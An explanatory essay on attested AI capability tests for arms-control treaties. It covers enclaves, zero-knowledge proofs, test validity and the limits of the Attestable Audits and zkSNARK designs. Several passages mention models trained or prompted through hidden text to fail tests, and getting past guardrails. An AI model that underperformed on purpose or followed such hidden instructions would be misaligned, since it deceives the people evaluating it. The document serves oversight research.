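# Attested AI capability evaluations: what they prove, and how rival states could agree on the tests

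## What an attestation states, and what makes a test valid

An attested capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, run so that an outsider can check the run without seeing the model or the test questions. It is useful when a model's developer and its examiner do not trust each other, and rival states are the hardest case. Suppose two rival states agree to halt the training of any model that can give serious help with a weapon. One state then reports that its model scored below the agreed threshold and includes an attestation, which is signed or cryptographic evidence that a stated program ran on stated inputs and gave a stated output. The other state has to decide whether the test ran as reported, and whether a low score on that test means that the model cannot give such help. The attestation is evidence only about the run, but the agreement's trigger, the finding that obliges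 the parties to halt, depends on what the model can do.

### How a state can prove what it ran

The simplest tool is the hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. According to the hash standard of NIST, the US standards institute, any change to a file will very probably change its hash, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible in practice. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can be hashed like any other file. A state can therefore publish its model's hash before the test, which binds the state to that model without revealing it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If the state later swaps in a weaker model, the hashes will not match. Parties can commit to tests in the same way. If the contents are easy to guess, the committing party adds a secret random string before hashing, because its rival could otherwise hash every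 likely candidate and compare.

A commitment fixes a file but gives no evidence about what anyone did with it afterwards. One way to get such evidence is to use an enclave, a hardware-isolated and encrypted part of a processor (also called a trusted execution environment). Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), who piloted the method on a proprietary Google model, explain how it works in *Double Blind Evals*. The chip maker burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the owner of the data centre cannot read the weights or the questions. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting hashes.

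In remote attestation, a distant party checks that signed report. The IETF, the main internet standards body, defines three roles in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" decides whether to trust the attester. Here the attester is the enclave in the tested state's data centre and the relying party is the rival state. The verifier compares the report with the hashes of the software that both sides have approved, and checks that it contains a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The comparison is of little use unless the rival knows which software the approved hashes stand for, so Trask and colleagues want software that any outsider can rebuild from public source code and hash for themselves.

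All this depends on trusting the hardware. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude and the chip's secrets stay secret. Two companies can often accept that condition, but it is harder for two states to accept, because one of them may both own the data centre and have legal power over the chip maker. Bicakci (2026) warns in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that state-level adversaries with access to a processor's internal specifications may be able to forge attestations that ordinary attackers could not.

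A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the chip maker, because its security depends on mathematical assumptions. It lets one party convince another that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else about the secret inputs. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for a proof that a reported score came from the declared test set and the committed model under a specified protocol. Such proofs require much more computation, however, and Bicakci judged in April 2026 that they remained computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

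Both methods aim at faithful execution, the property that the committed test ran, unaltered, on the committed model.

### The attested statement and the treaty's claim

The parties commit to an evaluation specification, which defines every part of the test. It contains the tasks, the harness, the elicitation, the scoring rule and the threshold. The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, its memory and the number of attempts it gets. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that examiners use to get the model's best performance. Changing any part of the specification can change the result. For example, a model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed in twenty. If the specification leaves the number of attempts open, the tested state can choose it and still hold a genuine attestation.

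Write $M$ for the model, $E$ for the specification and $R$ for the result. The attested statement is then

$$S:\quad \mathrm{hash}(M)=h_M,\quad \mathrm{hash}(E)=h_E,\quad \text{and running } E \text{ on } M \text{ gave } R.$$

The protocol in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) binds a model, audit code and a dataset to a result in nearly the same way. The auditor and the regulator agree on the code and the dataset before the protocol begins, so the cryptography does not supply that agreement.

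The treaty turns on a different claim. Let $C(M)$ be the model's capability to help with the weapon and $L$ the level at which the states have agreed to halt:

$$T:\quad C(M)\ \geq\ L.$$

The state with the low score wants its rival to believe that $T$ is false, but neither $C$ nor $L$ appears in $S$. Bicakci makes the same point about using AI to score grant applications: if an agency's scoring rubric is flawed, an attestation shows only that the agency applied it consistently.

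Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the general form of the missing step. A measurement supports a substantial inference only together with further assumptions:

$$\text{measurement} \wedge \text{assumptions} \rightarrow \text{inference}.$$

For a negative result under the treaty, at least five assumptions have to hold:

1. Right model: $M$ is the model that the agreement is about, and the state is not holding back a stronger one.
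2. Adequate elicitation: the examiners got $M$ to perform about as well as a determined user could.
3. Tasks that represent the danger: a model able to give serious help with the weapon would succeed at the tasks in $E$.
4. Correct scoring: $R$ reflects what the model could and could not do on those tasks.
5. A justified threshold: a score below the line goes with a capability below $L$.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the measurement theorist Michael Kane's comparison of such steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the whole inference may fail, however sound the other steps are.

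### Where each premise can fail

A hash identifies a file but does not show where that file stands in a state's research programme, so a state with two models could commit to the weaker one. Selective submission already happens in commercial testing, though there the aim is a high score. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. A state that wanted to avoid a trigger would submit the lowest scorer. An attestation also covers only one version of a model, because further training changes the weights and therefore the hash.

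A test can only find the capabilities that examiners manage to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that poor elicitation produces false negatives, where evaluators wrongly believe that a system is incapable. For tests of misuse, they suggest that evaluators may need two things ordinary users don't have, a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. If a model refused to answer every question, an enclave would accurately record the refusals, but the record wouldn't show whether the model could have answered. Prior knowledge of the tasks can also distort the results. Freiesleben and Zezulka require test data to be independent of the model, usually because a model that has trained on the answers scores too high. A state under this treaty wants low scores instead, and could train its model to fail the tasks it knows about.

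The tasks will usually be proxies, harmless exercises that examiners use in place of dangerous ones because they think both need the same skill. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a negative result is informative only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could do the dangerous task without the skill the proxy tests, failing the proxy proves little. They think this premise may be defensible for misuse by people, provided that the evaluators understand the threat as well as the malicious actors do, but they see no clear way to defend it for AI systems acting on their own. A positive result needs the converse, that success at the proxy is close to sufficient for the dangerous task. A tested state disputing a trigger can therefore argue on different grounds from a rival disputing a pass. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026)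 describes existing safety benchmarks as dependent on chains of proxies whose validity their designers assume without justification.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports many threats to scoring in evaluations that record only final outcomes. An agent might pass because it found the answer key, or fail because a software fault disabled its tools. Either score would be misleading, even though the run was faithful.

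The attested score $R$ is exact, but it is only a rough estimate of how the model would perform across all the relevant tasks. Suppose a model solves 17 of 50 tasks, or 34%, and the threshold is 40%. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of all the relevant ones, the 95% range around that score runs from roughly 21% to 47%, which includes the threshold. Because the agreement is about halting training, the threshold must also be far enough below the dangerous level of capability for the parties to notice a model approaching that level. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that no method existed to predict the size of that gap, or even whether there is one.

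Research on image recognition suggests that fixed thresholds are a fragile choice. Freiesleben and Zezulka review what researchers have learned about ImageNet, for years the field's standard test. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set using the original procedure in 2019, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how good any model is. Weapons-related tests may behave differently, but if they do not, a treaty that triggers at an absolute score relies on the less dependable kind of claim. Comparison with a reference model whose capability both sides already accept would be more reliable.

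### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence, that can't be observed directly, so a test has to measure it through things that can. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate such tests in 1955. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. The paper separates four elements. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the claim is whatever researchers conclude from the scores. An evaluation specification contains the task and the metric, so its hash covers both. The specification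 could also define the phenomenon, but hashing that definition would not make the tasks fit it.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence about whether a test is valid. Content validity concerns whether the test covers the whole construct or only the part that is easy to measure. Criterion validity concerns whether scores correlate with an outside standard, such as performance in real use. Convergent and discriminant evidence comes from comparison with other tests, since scores should correlate with measures of related abilities but not with measures of unrelated ones.

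All this works in some medical cases. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Gulshan and colleagues showed in 2016 that an AI system did this with high sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it caught) and high specificity (the share of healthy cases it cleared). They could measure both because the disease leaves visible marks on the retina and ophthalmologists had graded the same photographs. Mukundan and colleagues add that even this evidence shows only how well the system detects the disease, not whether a clinic should act on its output.

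A test for help with weapons has no such panel of graders to begin with, and running it more often does not make up for the lack. Mukundan and colleagues give the formal reason. Let $O$ be everything that one can observe, here the attested scores, and $Z$ the hidden attribute, here the capability. For any rule $q(z\mid o)$ that links the two,

$$p_q(o,z)=p(o)\,q(z\mid o)$$

fits the observations equally well. One such rule reads a low score as an incapable model, and another reads it as a capable model that the examiners failed to draw out. Perfect knowledge of $p(o)$ cannot decide between them. To exclude one reading, the parties need evidence of another kind, for example the score after fine-tuning, or a trial in which people attempt related work with the model's help.

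AI researchers have mostly not collected evidence of this sort. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, while 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those are academic benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, and a test that two governments commission could be far more careful. But it would still be hard to check against existing benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that few if any have gone through construct validation, so even if a new test's results match an old one's, both tests may be invalid.

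### What attestation adds, in numbers

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the value and the limit of an attestation. Suppose the rival state starts with a probability of 0.2 that the model is capable ($T$ is true). The test has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it misses one capable model in five, and a specificity of 0.9, so it wrongly flags one harmless model in ten. Without attestation, a state with a capable model fakes a negative result 30% of the time and otherwise reports honestly. A state with a harmless model always reports honestly.

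A capable model can then produce a negative report in two ways. The state fakes it, with probability 0.3, or the state runs the test and the test misses, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Together that makes 0.44. A harmless model produces a negative report with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{capable}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{0.2\times0.44}{0.2\times0.44+0.8\times0.9}=\frac{0.088}{0.808}\approx0.109.$$

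Now let attestation rule out faking altogether. Only the misses remain, so 0.44 falls to 0.2:

$$P(\text{capable}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.9}=\frac{0.04}{0.76}\approx0.053.$$

Attestation has halved the rival's remaining doubt. Because no faking is left to remove, any further reduction has to come from a better test. Raising the sensitivity to 0.95 would bring that doubt down to about 0.014. An attested test with a sensitivity below 0.56 would leave the rival more worried than the original test did without attestation, because it would miss a larger share of capable models than the original test let through by faking and misses combined.

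Repeating the attested test makes a negative result more convincing only if its misses are at least partly due to chance. If they were pure chance, two negatives in a row would lower the probability that the model has the capability to about 0.012. If the test misses because its tasks leave out the route a capable model would take, every run misses for the same reason and the probability stays near 0.053. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this distinction between reliability and validity, noting that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

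### Opposed interests in the test itself

The calculation assumed a fixed test, but the two states would have to negotiate one, and their interests differ. The tested state gains from an insensitive test, which would let it keep training a dangerous model with a genuine attestation, while its rival gains from an oversensitive test, which would halt a competitor whether or not its model is dangerous. The comparison below of three hypothetical tests uses the same starting probability of 0.2 and assumes perfect attestation.

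| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of a trigger | Probability of capability after a negative | Probability of capability after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test from the example | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.053 | 0.67 |
| Tested state's preference | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.150 | 0.88 |
| Rival's preference | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.024 | 0.32 |

Under the tested state's preferred test, an attested negative result leaves a 0.150 probability that the model is dangerous. This is worse for the rival than the 0.109 left by an unverified report of a negative result on the better test. Under the rival's preferred test, about two-thirds of halts would stop harmless models. Even with the test from the example, about one flagged model in three would be harmless, so a state whose model was flagged would have a reasonable objection.

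Reciprocity softens the conflict somewhat. If one specification applies to both states, a state that demands an absurdly strict test must submit its own models to it. This works best when the two states have similar capabilities. When one state is ahead, its models reach the threshold first, so it bears most of the burden of a strict test, while the other state bears most of the risk of a lax one.

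Barnett and Thiergart propose that a regulator should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, have outside experts review the justifications, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. This is a workable default between a government and a company because the government can appoint the reviewers, but two rival states have no authority above them to do this. If an unjustified assumption halts training, the rival can force a halt by refusing to accept a justification. If training continues anyway, the tested state has little reason to justify anything. Either state can also raise a technically sound objection for purely strategic reasons, and the other can't tell whether that is the motive.

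Bicakci sees a related conflict of interest when the agency that runs an evaluation also keeps the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent custodian. For the two states, the conflict begins earlier, when $E$ is written. Neither state can safely let the other write it, and if the tasks are too dangerous or too secret to share, neither can simply read what the other has written.

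## Attestable Audits and zero-knowledge evaluation proofs

Two published designs for proving an evaluation assume that the parties have already agreed on a test. Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues, runs the test inside an enclave. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. Both groups had in mind commercial developers who want customers to believe a good score. Some of the steps are much less useful to a state under the treaty, which wants its rival to believe a poor score.

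### The three protocols of Attestable Audits

The enclave design involves a model provider who will not share the weights, a regulator, an auditor who shows the test only to the regulator, and users who want to know which model is answering them. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and dataset before anything runs, and no later step checks their choice. An attestation would be equally genuine if the test they chose were irrelevant to the capability being evaluated. Two rival states would have to agree on the code and dataset without a regulator.

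Each protocol starts the same way. A new enclave boots from a public software image and creates a key pair, with a public key for encryption and a secret key that stays inside the enclave. The enclave then publishes an attestation report that covers both the software and the public key. Anyone who has checked the report can encrypt a file with that key and know that only the approved software can decrypt it.

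Enclaves have limited memory, so the prepare protocol quantises the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The provider uploads the encrypted model $M$, and the enclave decrypts it, makes a smaller copy $M_q$ and hashes both. The chip signs the two hashes together as evidence that the small copy came from the large model, and the signed statement goes into a public log.

In the audit protocol, the provider uploads $M_q$, and the auditor uploads the code and data. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, which prevents a malicious test or model from tampering with the hashing and signing. The code outputs one aggregate result $R$, which the enclave publishes to the log with a signed statement. According to the paper's text, the statement binds the hashes of the model and the audit to the result, but the pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing function and publishes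 $R$ separately. A real implementation would have to sign $R$ as well, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

The inference protocol serves people who use the model after the audit. A new enclave downloads the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own start-up report. When the provider loads the model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the logged one. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets the answer with a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and $R$. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the user can later show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. This is one of the few ways attestation can help with validity, because the provider cannot deny that a model that passed its test gave a harmful answer.

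The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so every party had to trust Amazon. "Attestable Audits" suggests repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, which would let each party rely on the attestation it prefers. Two rival states could each pick a maker, but the weights and the questions would be less secure, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose them.

### One model, several faithful scores

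Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, XSum has news articles to summarise, and ToxicChat has real user messages, some of which try to draw out toxic replies. The researchers ran a 4-bit version of the model both in an enclave and on ordinary processors, and a 16-bit version on a graphics chip (GPU).

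| Run | Precision | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 4-bit | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 4-bit | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 4-bit | 48.6% | 1.7% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU | 16-bit | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

Only the first row comes from an enclave, but suitable hardware could have attested all four MMLU scores, and every attestation would have been true. If a treaty set its trigger at 50%, the same 4-bit copy would reach it in two runs and fall below it in the third. The paper attributes the differences between these three runs to random sampling of the model's words. Its settings list a fixed random seed, so specifying a seed was apparently not enough to make the runs agree. With 500 questions, the 95% range around 51.4% is about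 47% to 56%, which includes all three scores.

The scoring rule matters even more. The prompt asked for a single letter, and the model sometimes wrote something else. The enclave run scores 51.4% if the scorer counts those answers as wrong and 57.4% if it leaves them out. Under a 55% threshold, the choice of rule would decide whether training stops. Counting those answers as wrong also gives a state an easy way to lower its score, because a model trained to ignore the requested format loses points without losing knowledge.

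Lower precision may explain less of the gap to the GPU than the table suggests. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, the 4-bit copy got 56.2% of its readable answers right and an 8-bit copy got 57.5%. Schnabl and colleagues also give a figure of 54.6% for the 16-bit model, without explaining how it relates to 58.9%. The lower figure may count unreadable answers as wrong, while the higher one leaves them out. If so, the 16-bit model led by 3.2 points with unreadable answers counted as wrong and by 1.5 with them left out, and most of the 7.5-point gap in the table comes from mixing the two scoring rules. An attestation would not prevent such a mix-up, but anyone with access to a committed scoring program could check which rule produced each number.

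The paper compares its results with a published MMLU score of 66.7% for "LLaMa" under five-shot prompting, in which five solved examples precede each question. It attributes the remaining difference to prompting. But its source for the 66.7% is the 2023 paper that introduced the original LLaMA models, before Llama 3.1 existed. The citation therefore cannot establish that the score belongs to the model in the table, and some of the difference could come from comparing two different models. An attested score would have helped identify the model, because it comes with a hash of the weights tested. The scores would still not be directly comparable, because a test with five solved examples differs from a test with none.

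### From weights to a circuit

A zero-knowledge proof needs the model in another form. Software converts it into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, write the general form as

$$C(x,w)=y,$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $x$ the public input, $w$ a secret that only the prover knows and $y$ the public output. In an evaluation, $x$ is a test question, $w$ the model's weights and $y$ its answer. The proof convinces a verifier that the prover knows weights that turn this question into this answer.

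Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. For inputs (2, 3) and weights (4, 5), the circuit keeps a running total that starts at 0, goes to 2 × 4 = 8 and ends at 8 + 3 × 5 = 23. A constraint ties each total to the one before, so a prover who claims 24 cannot satisfy them all. Some steps are neither sums nor products, such as the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For these, the prover shows that the input and output appear together in a table computed in advance. South and colleagues add a further part to the circuit that hashes the weights. With $pk$ for the proving key that belongs to the circuit, each proof $\pi$ then has the form

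$$\mathrm{Prove}(pk,W,x,y)\rightarrow\pi\supset\{H(W),\,y\}.$$

The weights $W$ stay secret, but their hash $H(W)$ is public and must be the same in every proof. The model's general architecture leaks, because it determines the shape of the circuit.

Creating the keys requires random numbers that somebody must then destroy, because anyone who kept them could undermine the proofs. South and colleagues rely on a public ceremony with many contributors, which is secure if at least one contributor destroys their share. If both rival states contribute, each needs to trust only itself, which suits them better than trusting a single chip maker.

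Converting to whole numbers also involves rounding, which can shift the model's outputs by a few percent. The prover chooses how finely to round and can check the effect on the score before generating the compute-intensive proof. South and colleagues recommend this check to keep developers from losing accuracy by accident, but a state hoping for a low score could use it to find the rounding that damages the model most. The two states would therefore have to agree on the rounding in advance, as part of the evaluation specification.

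A test of 500 questions gives at least 500 proofs, which the prover can combine in three ways. The simplest is to publish them all in a bundle, which lets anyone recompute the score but reveals every answer. Another is to make one more proof that all the others are valid, which leaves the reader less to check but still reveals the answers. The most private option is a custom circuit that checks the proofs, compares the answers with the key and outputs only the score.

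Commercial developers have reason to prefer the last option, because a competitor can train a copy of a model on its published answers. But the answers also help show whether the test is valid. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where an overall accuracy figure can hide much better results for white and male faces. In the treaty case, the rival would need the full answers to tell whether the model failed on substance, refused, or wrote something the scorer could not read, because a proven total does not distinguish these cases.

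The proof does not cover the choice of dataset. In the basic design the questions are public, and South and colleagues accept that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". The prover could also keep the questions secret and publish only their hash, but the paper warns that such a result carries no information by itself. To make it meaningful, the prover would have to add separate proofs about the dataset, for instance about its properties. These could show that a secret test has 500 items, but experts would have to see the items to judge whether they represent the danger.

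The design has one advantage for choosing a test. Because the hash fixes the weights, anybody can propose new questions afterwards and ask for proofs about the same model. A rival could reveal its questions only after the tested state has committed to the weights. The state could then no longer train the model to fail those questions, although it could already have trained it to do badly on the whole subject.

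Later research has focused more on single answers than on evaluations. Peng and colleagues selected 27 representative studies from June 2017 to August 2025 and found that one of the main bottlenecks is the limited range of computations that circuits can express. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most work verifies inference, the step in which a model answers a question, and that few researchers have tackled training or data preparation.

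### Which tests are easy to prove

That bottleneck affects some tests far more than others. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs its own proof. The largest language model that South and colleagues measured had about 250,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte proving key, although checking it took under three seconds. The computing resources needed rise roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

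An MMLU answer is a single letter, so one proof can cover it. South and colleagues contrast this with HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model writes short computer programs. At 46 minutes per token, a program of 200 tokens would take more than six days to prove, unless several machines worked in parallel. To keep the program private, the prover would also have to use a circuit to prove that the tokens came in the right order and that the program ran and gave the right output.

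Agent tasks are even harder. The model might search the web, write code, read the error messages and try again, perhaps for hours. A circuit has a fixed size, but nobody knows in advance how many steps the model will take. The web pages and error messages also come from other systems. A proof can establish what the model did with a web page, but evidence of what the page contained has to come from elsewhere, such as a signature from the site.

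Enclaves are more flexible because they run ordinary programs. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called OpenClaw in one, with access to web search and an outside language model. The attested code specifies which outside services the agent calls and how, and Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those services. The enclave increased response times by 34% on average.

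Running the model itself in an enclave can be much slower. At the 1.84 tokens per second that Schnabl and colleagues measured, an agent that generates a million tokens would need more than six days, against less than an hour and a half on their GPU. The enclave run also cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU run. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues say their approach works well for small, hand-crafted datasets, and they expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as a factor of five, which would make long tasks much more practical.

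The parties therefore have a practical reason to choose question sets, and the tested state may also have a strategic one. It can reasonably argue that only a mathematically proven result should oblige anyone to halt training. If its rival accepts this, only tests made up of short questions with short answers will be eligible. These tests measure knowledge well but are much less informative about whether a model can complete a long project despite setbacks, which it may need to do to give serious help with a weapon.

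A calculation shows how costly the trade can be. As before, suppose the rival starts with a probability of 0.2 that the model is capable, and that either test clears nine harmless models in ten. A question set comes with a perfect proof but detects only half of the capable models. An agent test detects 90% of them but runs in an enclave, and a state with a capable model manages to forge the result 5% of the time. A capable model then gets a negative result on the agent test with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, against 0.5 on the question set. After a negative result, Bayes' rule gives

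$$\text{question set: }\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.9}\approx0.12,\qquad \text{agent test: }\frac{0.2\times0.145}{0.2\times0.145+0.8\times0.9}\approx0.04.$$

The less secure test leaves the rival with about a third as much doubt as the more secure one. The two would be equally informative only if forgery succeeded about 44% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and a question set that detected 90% of capable models would easily be the better test. But they suggest that the states should first ask which test detects the capability, and then how well they can secure it.

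### The committed model and the fielded one

Even with a good test and a perfect proof, an audit covers only the model that was tested. The prepare protocol deliberately lets a provider audit the quantised copy and deploy the full model, on the grounds that auditing the copy is a valid approximation. The signed statement proves only that the copy came from the full model. How closely the two perform has to be measured, and it varies with the test. In experiments by Schnabl and colleagues, the 4-bit copy and the 16-bit full model gave toxic replies at nearly the same rate, but the copy scored 0.47 on a measure of summary similarity, while the full model scored 0.58.

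Testing a quantised copy probably understates the full model's capability. That is a conservative error for a developer who wants a high score, but it is dangerous under the treaty, because the copy may score below the threshold when the model that the state uses would have scored above it. The rival should therefore insist on a test of the full model, or on a lower threshold with evidence of how much capability the quantisation removes.

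Fine-tuning poses a more serious version of the same problem. Further training changes the hash, so an enclave following the inference protocol will, as intended, refuse to load a model that the state has fine-tuned since the audit. But Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the prepare step could also cover changes such as fine-tuning. The log would then record that the new model descends from the audited one, and the old score would seem to carry over. Rounding usually reduces a model's capabilities, but fine-tuning can add new ones. A model descended from an audited one therefore still needs a new audit, because it may have gained the capability that the test looked for.

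A provider might also submit one model and deploy another. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, giving the example of a vendor who makes a model safer with some loss of performance, publishes the safety results, and then serves customers the original. The inference protocol of Schnabl and colleagues protects customers well against this, because every answer comes with a signature over the model's hash and a substitute model cannot produce the right signature.

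Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to accompany every answer, so South and colleagues propose that users challenge some answers afterwards. The provider must then prove that the committed model can produce the challenged answer. If users challenge one answer in a hundred at random, a provider who substitutes another model for 300 answers has a 95% chance of being challenged on at least one of them. But as the paper acknowledges, the proof shows only that the provider has a model that can give that answer, not that this model gave it at the time. A substitute that gave the same answer as the committed model would therefore go unnoticed.

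Both remedies depend on a user who receives the answers and wants to check them. A rival state does not receive answers from the other's weapons laboratory. If the tested state secretly uses a stronger model, the users are its own scientists, who have no reason to ask for an attestation or pass one on. Neither design rules out a copy of the audited weights running elsewhere, with better tools and more attempts than the test allowed.

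The difficulty comes from the kind of claim that the designs were built to support. South and colleagues want to assure the public that a model exists which achieves the published score. The treaty needs a claim about every model that the state holds:

$$\text{proven: }\exists M:\ \mathrm{score}(M)=R;\qquad \text{needed: }\forall M\text{ held by the state}:\ C(M)<L.$$

One model with the reported score is enough to support a developer's claim of 90%, but it means almost nothing when a state reports 20%, because anybody can produce a weak model. The state could strengthen its case with what Peng and colleagues call verifiable training, a proof that a declared training procedure on committed data produced the weights. That would establish where the submitted model came from, but it wouldn't rule out a second, hidden model. The rival would need evidence about the state's chips and training runs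 for that, which no evaluation of the submitted model can supply.

### What the papers of 2026 leave unproved

Several papers published in 2026 describe what attestation leaves unproven, and they mostly agree. Jin and colleagues provide the clearest measurements. Their system attests that an agent's answer passed through a guardrail, a program that screens for harmful content. They simulated 210 attempts to tamper with the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer, and verification caught them all. Yet one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. An answer that the guardrail wrongly cleared would still carry a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They add that a developer can study an open-source guardrail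 and learn to get past it. A treaty faces the same problem if a state knows the test in advance.

Bicakci, writing about AI that scores grant applications, notes that attestation does not guarantee that the rubric is sound, the hardware has not been compromised, the model is good, the model is free of biases from its training data, or the software strips every hidden instruction out of applicants' documents. Hidden instructions could also affect evaluations. If one side writes some of the files in a test, it could hide text in them that tells the model to fail, and the enclave would accurately record the failure.

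Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way to grade the independence of an audit. They warn that a high grade for a badly designed audit "buys only well-attested irrelevance". They also treat what a record covers as a separate question from who could have altered it, and report coverage beside the grade. In their example, a company hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those, the tool had stopped at exactly its size limit. The hashes of such files are correct, and anyone could sign or attest them, but they cover only the beginning of each file.

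Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the examiners excluded and why. The experiment by Schnabl and colleagues would need such a record because their software skipped any prompt that was too long for the model's input window. This is harmless in a feasibility test, but the longest tasks may be the most informative ones in a treaty test, and an attested score that omitted them without disclosure would be misleading.

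According to *AI Identity* (2026), an enclave will faithfully execute whatever code it receives, and neither attestation nor an audit trail can verify that an agent's intent was legitimate. In a capability test, a model that deliberately underperforms therefore leaves the same kind of attested record as one that cannot do the task.

Attestation is still needed despite these limits, as a numerical model by Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrates. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor's technology differs from that of the audited system, and how strong an adversary the evidence can withstand. The attested run by Schnabl and colleagues gets the top grade for evidence. The model estimates how likely each of the 64 combinations of grades is to uncover various faults, using assumed rather than measured probabilities. No combination without attested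 evidence has any chance of uncovering records that somebody fabricated before committing to them, which is the fault a suspicious rival fears most. Of the 16 combinations with attested evidence, 12 have some chance of uncovering every fault. The other four fail because the audited party reviews itself, as would a state that attested a test of its own choosing.

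## The double-blind pilots of 2024 and 2026

An outside evaluator testing a company's proprietary model has usually had two options. It can send its questions to the company's servers, where the company can read them, or ask for the weights, which the company will almost never hand over. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as a choice about which side takes the risk. (OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for computing on data that its owners keep secret.) Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights just to keep its questions secret. They add that evaluators who do get the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, and that some are its employees. A rival state would hardly accept the word of such evaluators, however well informed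 they may be.

Demand for outside testing is growing. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Illinois passed a law in July that will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that one group of evaluators complained that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

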